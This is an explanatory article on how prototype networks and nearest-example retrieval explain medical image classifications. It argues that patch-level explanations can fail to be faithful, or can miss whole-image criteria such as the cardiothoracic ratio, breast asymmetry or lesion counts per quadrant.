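# Prototype-Based and Example-Based Explanations for Medical Image Classifiers, and Their Limits for Whole-Image Decisions

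## What it means to explain a diagnosis by similar images

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and returns a label or score, such as "pneumonia", a probability of cancer or a grade of eye disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled images instead of following rules written by a programmer. They can be very accurate, but they compute each answer using millions of learned numbers, and a doctor cannot tell from the label why the network gave it.

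Some medical image classifiers explain a diagnosis by marking a patch of the new image and showing a similar patch from a training image beside it, with a score for how closely the two match. The training patch stands for a patch prototype, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that represents a typical image part, such as the spiky margin of a malignant breast mass. Most medical versions are based on ProtoPNet, a network designed for ordinary photographs. Other systems give nearest-example explanations, which show whole training images, either those most similar to the new case or those that most influenced the prediction.

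Both kinds of display show what an image resembles. A doctor who must decide whether to rely on the label may instead need to know what made the model choose it. Whether the resemblance explains the model's decision depends on how the network turns an image into a label, and on whether the label concerns one spot or the whole image.

### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. In a convolutional network, the type that ProtoPNet and many medical classifiers use, each layer slides a small window of learned weights over the grid, multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. Each sum becomes one value in the next grid. After many layers, the result is a coarse grid called the feature map, with a vector in every cell. A common design turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 7 by 7 cells, with several hundred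 numbers or more in each. A few of these numbers may track something a radiologist would recognise, such as a sharp edge, but most don't match any named feature.

An ordinary classifier then averages the vectors over all 49 cells. The averaged vector is an embedding of the image: a list of numbers that represents it, so that software can compute the distance between two images as the distance between their lists. For each class the network also holds one learned weight per number, and the weighted sum is the logit, the raw score for that class:

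logit(c) = b(c) + w(c,1)·a(1) + w(c,2)·a(2) + …

Here a(1), a(2) and so on are the averaged numbers, the w's are the weights for class c, and b(c) is a constant. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 2.0 for "disease" and 0.5 for "healthy" become probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. The label is the class with the highest probability, or "disease" whenever the probability of disease passes a threshold the developer chose. A prototype network changes the middle of this sequence by comparing the vectors in the cells with its prototypes and using the resulting similarity scores to compute the logits.

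Each of the 49 cells in the feature map normally depends on an area of the image much larger than 32 by 32 pixels, called its receptive field. This is easy to miss in displays for doctors, which usually lay the map over the image so that each cell covers only a square of that size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the receptive field with an input of 3 by 3 pixels. A 2 by 2 window slides over the input and produces a 2 by 2 grid, in which every value depends on four pixels. A second 2 by 2 window turns that grid into a single number, which depends on all nine pixels. Every further layer widens the area, and in a deep network the receptive field can exceed the image itself.

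Only pixels inside the receptive field can affect the cell. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that their influence falls off quickly from the centre, roughly along a bell curve, and that the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, that a displayed patch may rely on pixels outside its box. How much it relies on them has to be measured in each network, because the architecture alone does not determine it.

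### Built-in or post-hoc, faithful or plausible

An explanation is built-in when it consists of quantities that the model uses to reach its prediction. The similarity scores of a prototype network are built-in because the network computes its logits from them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, such as one that produces a heatmap of an existing classifier's input. Counterfactual images are also post-hoc. A counterfactual is a realistic version of the original image, changed as little as possible to make the classifier give a different answer. Retrieval of similar training images is often post-hoc too, because an ordinary classifier doesn't use stored images to make a prediction.

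The similarity score in a built-in explanation is part of the model's calculation, but the image on the screen represents that score and can misrepresent it. Le and colleagues add that comparing an image with reference vectors does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a plain linear classifier. In their view, interpretability depends on how the designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real images and validate them.

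Two terms for judging explanations come from research on language software and also apply to images. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sentences that sound right, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the computation that produced the label.

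Plausibility is also much easier to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers often quantify it by how closely the model's highlights resemble highlights people drew. The medical counterpart is the overlap between a heatmap and a region of interest, the area an expert has marked as showing the disease. High overlap means that the heatmap agrees with the expert, but the network could still have based its label on something else, such as a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature, like a text marker on the film, that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

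A convincing explanation that misrepresents the model may be worse than none. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A radiologist who accepts a wrong label because the matching patch looks right is in a similar position. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes the same danger for biomedical users, and notes that user studies can assess plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to the user) but not faithfulness (whether it is true of the model).

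### Why comparison with known cases appeals to doctors

Doctors seem to diagnose partly by resemblance. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991), medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders in three experiments. They did better when they had already seen a similar case in the same setting. A similar case helped more than a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the benefit did not come merely from having the disease in mind. The benefit also appeared after a two-week delay, and it was much the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or reasoned through alternatives before choosing.

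In *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, Norman and Brooks (1997) estimated that specific similarity explains about 30% of dermatological diagnosis. They also found that about 40% of the errors that residents, general practitioners and dermatologists made were on slides with a typical appearance.

How similar two images look also depends on what the viewer has learned. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people without medical knowledge rated the similarity of skin lesions before and after learning to sort them into ten categories, and the training changed which lesions looked alike to them. A network's measure of similarity likewise depends on its training task, so two images that lie close together in its embedding may not look alike to a dermatologist, or may look alike for a different reason.

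In computer science, case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar old one. Roger Schank and his students at Yale laid its foundations in the early 1980s, and the usual account has four steps. The system retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution where the new problem differs, and retains the result for later. A doctor goes through all four when recalling an earlier patient, asking whether the same diagnosis fits, allowing for the differences and remembering the outcome. An image classifier that displays a similar scan covers much less of the cycle and leaves the revision to the doctor, who has to notice how the two scans differ. Some developers also use the term loosely, describing patch networks as case-based because the patches come from training scans. Le and colleagues reserve "case-based" for explanations by whole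 examples and call explanations by patches "part-based".

### Decisions that belong to the whole image

A whole-image decision is the single label or score that a classifier gives an entire image. Many medical labels are of this kind and depend on more than one place in the image. They may depend on size, count, symmetry or overall appearance as well as on one spot.

Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest cavity, measured between the inner edges of the ribs. According to *CELM*, a paper on automated diagnosis of enlarged hearts, the average ratio is between 0.42 and 0.50, and a value above 0.50 indicates enlargement. A heart 15 centimetres wide has a ratio of 0.54 in a chest 28 centimetres wide and 0.47 in a chest 32 centimetres wide, so it counts as enlarged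 only in the smaller chest. A patch from the heart's border could look identical in both films. Portable X-rays can also magnify the heart, as *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* cautions. A network can label hearts as enlarged without computing anything like this ratio. It may have found some other cue that goes along with the label, and a doctor would want to know if it had.

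For the breast, the relevant comparison is between left and right. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* (Cîrlig, Florescu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a focal asymmetry between the two breasts can be suspicious, and describes a classifier that takes paired crops of both breasts from chest CT scans of 89 patients. Each diagnosis applied to the whole examination, so in training every crop from a cancer patient was labelled "malignant", including crops of the healthy breast. A patch from such a scan can therefore have a false label. The classifier performed close to chance, with an area under the curve of 0.55 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so the study offers no evidence that asymmetry helps on CT.

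Mammograms provide better evidence. Mirai is a network that predicts a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. To test whether its predictions depend on differences between the breasts, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, built a simpler model that uses only localised left-right differences. On 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients, the two models' scores correlated at 0.68 for one-year risk and 0.70 for risk at four to five years. The simpler model was less accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.79 against Mirai's 0.84 for one-year risk. The one-year correlation accounts for a little under half of the variation in Mirai's scores, and two models can agree for different reasons, so the evidence is suggestive and indirect. To the extent that Mirai does rely on asymmetry, though, a patch from one breast could not show it.

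The severity of diabetic eye disease depends on the number and spread of lesions. Doctors divide the retina into four quadrants, and *Comparative analysis of retinal vascular structural parameters* lists three findings, any one of which makes the disease severe if new vessels have not yet begun to grow. One is more than 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant. An eye with 21 in every quadrant, or 84 in all, meets this criterion, while an eye with 120 in only two quadrants does not. The Austrian guideline *Diagnostics, treatment and monitoring of diabetic eye disease (Update 2026)* (2026) counts microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls, together with the haemorrhages, but still requires them in all four quadrants. Showing one haemorrhage beside a similar one from a training image would be correct but would leave out the count.

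The other two findings, beaded veins in two quadrants and abnormal small vessels in one, are each enough for the grade. One patch could therefore show all the evidence for one patient's grade but little of the evidence for another's, even though the classifier gave both the same label.

### How much research there is, and how much of it tests the explanations

Prototype methods have spread quickly in medical imaging. Le and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to 7 November 2026, includes 486 studies found by searching four databases and following up references. The earliest study dates from 2019, and 401 appeared in 2024 or later. Of the 486, 234 concern classification and 200 concern segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour pixel by pixel. In segmentation, prototypes mostly serve to reduce the need for labelled data rather than to explain results to the user.

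Le and colleagues closely analyzed 101 core papers, 22 of them on classification. Of the 101, 26 give the user an explicit explanation, which is part-based in 20 papers and case-based in 6. Only four of these 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. In the others, the developers showed a few hand-picked images, checked whether heatmaps overlapped lesions that experts had marked, or reported scores for the prototypes themselves.

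The figure of four in 26 describes the more ambitious end of the field. In classification and segmentation, Le and colleagues admitted a paper to the core only if it changed the prototype design, appeared in a well-ranked journal or conference, and measured what the prototypes contributed. They left out routine applications of an existing design to a new organ or dataset. The remaining 212 classification studies are unlikely to have tested faithfulness more often, but Le and colleagues did not record whether they did.

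They also left out ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval, in which software finds the closest images in a fixed gallery of embeddings that were not used to train the network. Their search string deliberately omitted general nearest-neighbour terms to avoid too many irrelevant results. The 486 studies would therefore not include a system that adds a row of similar past scans to an existing classifier, and evidence on such systems has to come from other studies.

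## How a prototype network turns patches into a diagnosis

ProtoPNet computes its logits only from comparisons between cells and prototypes, without averaging the feature map. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed it in *This Looks Like That* to identify 200 bird species and 196 car models. The training labels gave only the species or model, not the locations of parts such as beaks or headlights. Most medical versions keep ProtoPNet's logit calculation but change one or two steps.

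### From the feature map to the logits

Each of the 49 cells in ProtoPNet's feature map holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, whichever worked best in trials. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compare it with any cell. The network for classifying birds has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total.

The network first computes a distance. It subtracts the prototype from the cell's vector number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The result, d², is zero when the two vectors are identical and grows as they diverge. A formula then turns the distance into a similarity score:

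similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and the small constant ε keeps the score finite when d² is zero. The score is close to 0 at large distances, where the fraction is close to 1, and climbs steeply as the distance approaches zero. With ε = 0.0001, the score is 0.5 at d² = 1.54, 1.0 at d² = 0.58, 3.0 at d² = 0.052, and 9.2 for an exact match. The score is not a percentage or a probability, and a patch that scores 3.0 is not three times as similar as one that scores 1.0.

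Each prototype produces 49 similarity scores, one per cell, and max pooling keeps only the highest. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest score is 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The network computes the logit for a class by multiplying each prototype's highest score by a weight for that class and adding up the products. Each prototype belongs to one class, and in the first stage of training its weight is 1 for that class and −0.5 for every other class, so a close match to a benign prototype lowers the logit for malignancy.

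Suppose a network for breast masses has three malignant and three benign prototypes. On a new image, the malignant prototypes score 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the benign ones score 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 4.5 and 3.0, which gives these logits:

malignant = 1 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.0

benign = 1 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 4.5 = 0.75

After the softmax, the probability of malignancy is about 0.90. If the strongest-matching prototype had scored 0 instead of 3.0, the probability would be about 0.10. Three malignant prototypes at 1.5 each would also add up to 4.5 and give 0.90, but then no single patch would stand out as the reason. A doctor needs the full list of scores and weights to see how much of the total the top match supplied. Nothing else enters the logits, so the doctor could also recalculate the result from that list.

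### How the network learns its prototypes

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat. In the first stage, the convolutional layers and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. Training lowers the combined total of the classification error, the clustering loss and the separation loss.

The clustering loss is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of that image's own class, averaged over all training images. The separation loss uses the smallest squared distance to a prototype of any other class, with a minus sign, so lowering the loss increases that distance. For example, if a malignant image's smallest squared distance is 0.2 to a malignant prototype and 0.9 to a benign one, the image contributes 0.2 to the clustering average and −0.9 to the separation average.

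The clustering loss is low if any one of the 49 cells is close to a prototype of the right class. The separation loss is low only if all 49 cells are far from every prototype of the wrong classes. Neither loss depends on where in the image a cell lies or on what it shows. If a text marker appeared only on malignant films, a prototype of the marker would satisfy both losses just as well as a prototype of a tumour.

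After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that need not exactly match any part of any image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell vector from the training images of the same class. The prototype is then identical to the vector for one cell of one training image, so the display can show a real patch for it.

Replacing the vectors changes the similarity scores, so it could also change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if each prototype moves only a little and the two highest logits are far enough apart. The required gap is 2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a prototype may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with three prototypes per class the gap must exceed 4.1. The proof assumes weights of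 0 between a prototype and the other classes, which makes the logits in the example above 4.5 and 3.0. Their gap of 1.5 is much too small. The guarantee therefore covers only confident predictions, and developers still need to remeasure accuracy after projection.

The third stage changes only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments of the form "this is one species because it does not look like another". If this stage set every −0.5 in the example to 0 and left the other weights at 1, the probability of malignancy would fall from 0.90 to 0.82, even though all six similarity scores stayed the same. In the original design, the penalty discourages negative weights but doesn't rule them out, although *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025),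 a survey of such networks, describes ProtoPNet's final weights as always positive. A doctor reading the scores therefore needs to know whether any negative weights remain.

Some prototypes show background. Their nearest training patches usually come from a mixture of classes, so software can find and remove them automatically.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the corresponding ordinary network, depending on which convolutional network Chen and colleagues started from. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but following the decision then means reading three sets of prototypes.

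### How software draws the box

The numbers in a ProtoPNet explanation come directly from the calculation, but the box on the image requires a further step. For each prototype, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the image by interpolation, which fills in values between the 49 originals. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels with the top 5% of values. The training patch comes from the same procedure, applied to the image that supplied the prototype during projection.

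In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or a square of roughly 50 by 50 if they lie together. If they lie in two separate places, the rectangle covers both and everything in between. The threshold is set separately for each map, so every prototype gets a box on every image, even when its best score is close to zero, and only the number beside the box distinguishes a close match from a poor one.

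Some displays show the enlarged map itself as a heatmap. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies ProtoPNet to breast masses, the heatmap lies over the image and highlights the part that most resembles the prototype. A heatmap can look much more detailed than the 49 numbers behind it. A second warm area may also look like additional evidence, but max pooling has discarded it, so it doesn't affect the score. Neither the box nor the heatmap shows the cell's wider receptive field.

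### Doctors' marks during training

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021, *IAIA-BL*) first trained an unmodified ProtoPNet on breast masses. It reached high accuracy on validation images but used regions irrelevant to the medical question. They therefore changed the training so that the location of a match mattered. On 30 images, a radiologist marked the parts of the mass margin that show its type. For the rest, they used rectangles that radiologists had drawn around the mass.

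The new training penalty is calculated from the enlarged similarity map. For a prototype of the correct margin type, it penalises any response outside the marked area. For a prototype of any other type, it penalises a response anywhere in the image. The marks are needed only for training. When the finished network classifies a new mass, a prototype can still match tissue outside the margin, but the training has made such matches less likely.

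IAIA-BL also replaces max pooling with an average of the highest 5% of scores. Its feature map has 14 by 14 cells, so the average covers nine of the 196. One cell at 3.0 and eight at 0.3 give a score of 0.6, while nine cells at 1.0 give 1.0. Max pooling would have ranked the first case higher. A prototype for a spiky margin therefore scores highest when a stretch of the margin matches, which is closer to how a radiologist would describe the finding. Barnett and colleagues found that this version classified margins better, perhaps because training adjusted nine cells at a time and depended less on where the best match fell.

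The network reaches its diagnosis in two steps. It first computes a score for each of three margin types: circumscribed (sharply bounded), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (spiky). It then combines only these three numbers:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

To obtain a probability, the network subtracts 155 from the malignancy score, divides by 100 and applies the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the margin scores were −10, −8 and 10, the malignancy score would be 300 and the probability about 0.81. Barnett and colleagues trained this second step after finishing the margin classifier, so that the malignancy labels could not alter the learned margin prototypes.

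A doctor can follow this route from patch to margin type to malignancy, but it leaves out much of what a doctor might consider. The input is a crop that a radiologist has already centred on a mass, and features such as the size of the mass can affect the result only by changing the margin scores. The restriction appeared to have little effect on accuracy. An ordinary network that could use the whole crop was slightly more accurate on malignancy, but the difference was within the margin of error on 75 test images.

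### Areas that fit the disease

A fixed patch suits a breast margin better than an enlarged heart, which occupies a large part of a chest X-ray. In *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the network selects the area. For each prototype, an extra part of the network gives every cell a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the sign of the disease is to appear there. The network multiplies each cell's vector by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with the prototype. The weighted area can be as small as a nodule or as large as the heart.

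The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each disease has three prototypes, and only those three contribute to its probability, so matches for other diseases never lower it. Training favours small areas and requires them to move with the image when the software rescales it.

Kim and colleagues tested XProtoNet on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. They compared it with versions that used ProtoPNet's fixed patches on the same underlying network. XProtoNet's mean area under the curve was 0.820, against 0.792 for the best patch size. For an enlarged heart it was 0.881, against 0.863 for the best patch size for that label. The patch version's prototype of an enlarged heart showed only part of a heart, and its similarity to one healthy X-ray was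 0.775. XProtoNet's prototype covered almost the whole heart, and its similarity to the same X-ray was negative.

A larger area does not by itself give the network a measurement of size. If the area doubled and every cell in it contained the same vector, the sum would double in length but keep its direction, so the cosine similarity would stay the same. Heart size can therefore affect the score only if the cell vectors already reflect it, or if the weighted area includes different structures in a larger heart. The contour on the screen shows which area the network used, but a doctor could not infer from it that the network had compared the heart's size with the chest's.

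XProtoNet can also use boxes that experts have drawn around the disease. When Kim and colleagues required the prototypes to come from inside these boxes, mean accuracy was practically unchanged, at 0.850 against 0.849. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes other work that adapts the shape of the prototype instead. Gen-ProtoPNet uses square and rectangular prototypes to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and MProtoNet extends the method to three-dimensional MRI scans of brain tumours.

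### A second branch for the whole image

In *Knowledge Distillation to Ensemble Global and Interpretable Prototype-based Mammogram Classification Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that a prototype network tends to be less accurate on mammograms because it relies on patches, while information from the whole breast, such as lesions spread over several places or the contrast between healthy and abnormal areas, may also help with the diagnosis. Their network, BRAIxProtoPNet++, therefore combines an ordinary classifier that uses the whole feature map with a ProtoPNet that has 200 cancer and 200 non-cancer prototypes. The two branches share the same convolutional layers.

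During training, the whole-image branch is a teacher for the prototype branch, a technique called knowledge distillation. The training loss includes a penalty unless the prototype branch gives the correct label a probability at least 0.2 higher than the whole-image branch does. If the whole-image branch gives cancer a probability of 0.7 on a cancer image, the penalty is 0.3 when the prototype branch gives 0.6 and zero when it gives 0.9 or more. Distillation raised the prototype branch's area under the curve from 0.886 to 0.896 on the main test set with one of the two convolutional networks that Wang and colleagues tried.

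Distillation can train the prototype branch to match the whole-image branch's outputs, but not to compute them the same way. The prototype branch still computes its probability from the best match of each prototype, so it has to find local patterns that correlate with whatever the whole-image branch has learned. If the whole-image branch relied on how lesions are spread across the image, the prototype branch could learn only patches that tend to accompany that spread.

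The final score is the average of the two branches' scores, but the explanation shows only the most strongly matching prototypes, which affect only one branch. Suppose the whole-image branch gives cancer a probability of 0.9 and the prototype branch gives 0.3. The average is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the label is "cancer", although the prototype branch alone would have given the opposite label. A doctor could detect such a case if the display showed both probabilities.

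Wang and colleagues' BRAIxProtoPNet++ also changes the projection step. In the original ProtoPNet, several prototypes can end up as nearly the same patch. BRAIxProtoPNet++ assigns its 400 prototypes one after another and skips any training image that has already supplied one, so each comes from a different image. This places the prototypes further apart in the embedding and gives a doctor more varied comparisons.

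### A scoring sheet that can stay empty

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that one prototype in earlier networks could refer to several real-world concepts. Each position in the cell vectors acts as a prototype, so a feature map with 768 numbers per cell has up to 768 prototypes, and there is no separate layer of stored prototype vectors. At every cell, a softmax across the prototypes turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1. Training pushes these shares towards a single prototype, so that each cell belongs mainly to one pattern.

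The network then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, which is the highest share the prototype reaches anywhere in the image. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), which compares several of these designs on mammograms, describes how training of the final layer then keeps only positive connections. Most possible connections have a weight of zero. The result is a scoring sheet in which a prototype with a presence score of 0.9 and a weight of 8 adds 7.2 points to its class.

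PIP-Net learns its prototypes in two stages. The first stage, which needs no labels, makes two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and trains the network to assign matching patches in both versions to the same prototype. The second stage uses labelled images to determine the weights and refine the prototypes. PIP-Net doesn't project its prototypes onto training patches, so a prototype isn't identical to any of them. The display shows training patches with high presence scores as examples of what activates the prototype, and the doctor has to work out what they have in common.

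When no relevant prototype appears in an image, all of PIP-Net's class scores stay at zero, and the network can abstain. ProtoPNet cannot abstain this way because its softmax always distributes a total probability of 1 among the classes. However, an unfamiliar image that contains one familiar patch still receives points from PIP-Net, so the network may not abstain on it.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on four sets of medical images. They counted a prototype as found in an image when its presence score was above 0.1.

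| Images | Task | Test accuracy | Prototypes in use | Average number found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | Malignant or benign | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bone X-rays | Abnormal or normal | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip X-rays | Fracture or none | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle X-rays | Fracture or none | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

The accuracy on skin images makes PIP-Net look better than it is, because only 361 of the 3,097 test images were malignant. A program that always answered "benign" would have been right 88% of the time. PIP-Net recognised 67% of the malignant lesions.

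A sheet with two or three patches for an ankle is easier to check than one with 14 for a skin lesion. Longer training shortens the sheet by removing more connections, but Nauta and colleagues note that with fewer prototypes, each is less likely to represent a single concept. A shorter sheet may therefore be harder to interpret, because one prototype can stand for both a fracture and a metal screw.

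Positive weights also make a normal result awkward to explain. PIP-Net cannot subtract points, so its evidence for "no fracture" has to consist of patches that look normal. That label applies to the whole image, but a normal patch of joint cannot rule out a break elsewhere in the bone, so the doctor has to check the rest of the film independently.

### Prototypes with names

In the displays described so far, a prototype gets a medical name only if someone inspects its patches or if its class is itself a finding, such as a spiculated margin in IAIA-BL. Some designs name their prototypes from the start. Proto-Caps, a network for lung nodules on CT scans, learns a separate vector for each attribute that radiologists grade, such as how round or how spiky a nodule is. It compares each vector with prototypes for that attribute and shows the doctor the training nodule that matches best, so the doctor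 can check the matches for roundness and spikiness separately.

Concept-based Similarity Reasoning (CSR, 2025) gives each finding, such as active tuberculosis or fluid around the lung, its own set of prototypes. It computes the highest cosine similarity for each prototype and combines the scores in a weighted sum to reach the final label. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) extends this design to 100 prototypes per finding and replaces the weighted sum with a graph network, which was supposed to use the fact that some findings tend to occur together.

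On a tuberculosis dataset, GRAPE raised the macro F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, from 0.728 to 0.866. The improvement was mostly in healthy patients and those with other illnesses, not in patients with active tuberculosis. GRAPE brought no gain on a larger chest X-ray collection with 14 findings. Khanbayov and colleagues report that the graph does not affect the trained network's output. In a single run, a generic network without a graph closed about 69% of the gap between the weighted sum and GRAPE, so most of the benefit seems to come from a more flexible final calculation.

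GRAPE's flexibility makes its explanations harder to read. In ProtoPNet or CSR, each prototype's contribution is its score times its weight, and the contributions add up to the logit. In GRAPE, the effect of one score can depend on the others, so a doctor can see which findings matched but cannot tell from the scores how much each one affected the diagnosis. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.993 on the tuberculosis dataset when Khanbayov and colleagues trained all its layers for the task, so the extra flexibility recovered only part of the accuracy lost through constrained training.

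GRAPE can also link the visual prototypes to text. A medical language model, BioViL-T, turns a written description of each finding into a vector, and training pulls that finding's prototypes towards it. In the experiments, this made the 100 prototypes for a finding nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, so they offered the doctor little variety. A prototype's name indicates the finding it was trained to represent, but does not guarantee that the matching patch shows that finding.

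GRAPE also adds a check on doctors' corrections to the model. A doctor can draw a box on the image and name the finding inside it. The network averages each finding's similarity scores within the box and issues a warning if another finding scores clearly higher than the one the doctor named. The warning means that the model's scores don't match the doctor's label, and either could be wrong. Khanbayov and colleagues tested the check by changing some of the names on expert boxes. On the tuberculosis images, it caught 85% of the changed names and raised false alarms on 16% of the correct ones. With stricter settings that kept false alarms below 8%, it caught only 56%. On the collection with 14 findings, a version of the check without its optional filter raised false alarms on 73% of the correctly named boxes.

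## How explanations by whole training images work

Software that gives nearest-example explanations can choose which whole training image to show by answering one of three questions:

- Which training images lie closest to the new image in the embedding? Nearest-neighbour search answers this.
- Which learned typical image is the new image closest to? A network with whole-image prototypes computes this.
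- Which training images would change the prediction if developers removed them and trained the network again? Influence functions estimate this.

The three questions can each lead to a different training image, and a doctor who sees only the image cannot tell which question it was chosen to answer.

### The closest images in an archive

Content-based image retrieval means searching an archive with an image instead of keywords. Denner, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) followed a standard procedure in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval in Radiology*. Software passes every archive image through a network, scales the embedding to length 1 and stores it. It then passes the new image through the same network, ranks the archive images by cosine similarity and displays the top results. The embeddings came from foundation models, which are large networks trained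 on broad collections of images for later use in many tasks.

Some classifiers use the neighbours to make the prediction. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the k training images closest to the new image and predicts their most common label. If k is 5 and four neighbours are malignant, it predicts "malignant", and the five images are a built-in explanation. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours of wrongly classified cases to see whether the embedding or the distance is at fault. However, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret when each case has very many features.

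With an ordinary classifier, retrieval is post hoc even if the embedding comes from the classifier's own last layer. If the embedding comes from a different network, the neighbours don't depend on the classifier, so a hospital could replace it with a worse one and the display would show the same images.

### When the nearest image gets a different label

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x1 and x2. The classifier's logit for disease is 2 times x1, so x2 does not affect it. The archive contains images A and B.

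| Image | x1 | x2 | Distance from the new image | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 1.0 | 0.0 | – | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| A | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Retrieval by distance displays B, which the classifier would label healthy at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier gives A almost the same output as the new image, but A is more than twice as far from it as B because A differs in the number that the classifier does not use. If x1 tracked heart width and x2 tracked film exposure, the doctor would see a film with similar exposure and a normal heart.

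Changing the measure of similarity does not remove the problem. Cosine similarity ranks A above B here (0.29 against −0.89), but it also gives an image at (0.1, 0.0) the maximum score of 1 because it points in the same direction as the new image, even though its logit is only 0.2.

Real embeddings have several hundred numbers, which leaves more room for such mismatches. In a two-class classifier, the gap between the logits depends on the embedding only along a single direction. Differences in any other direction change the distance between two images without changing the prediction. Training a classifier tends to bring images with the same label together in its last layer, so a case as extreme as B should be less common there than in an embedding from a general-purpose model.

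A real embedding can contain information about the label that its neighbourhoods reflect poorly. Denner and colleagues classified radiology images into 185 classes from fixed embeddings, using either nearest neighbours or learned linear weights. With embeddings from CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, the linear weights reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.743 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.673 for nearest neighbours. With BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text, the two were almost equal, at 0.713 and 0.711.

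### What the whole image adds and leaves out

For a whole-image decision, a complete image gives the doctor more to compare than a patch. A retrieved chest film shows the heart and the chest cavity together, so the doctor can judge their ratio. A retrieved retinal photograph shows how many haemorrhages there are and which quadrants they occupy. If the archive stores both breasts of each patient, a retrieved pair of mammograms shows any asymmetry.

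The display does not show which shared feature made the images similar. Two chest films may lie close together because both hearts are large, or because both patients are old, both have a pacemaker, or both films come from a portable machine. Santiago, Correia and colleagues similarly note in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes* that closeness in the embedding does not guarantee that the lesions in two skin photographs are similar.

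The kind of similarity that matters also depends on the doctor's task. In *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) note that a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis, its change in volume for monitoring treatment, and its location in an emergency. Current systems combine all of these into one distance, and none lets the doctor choose between them when searching.

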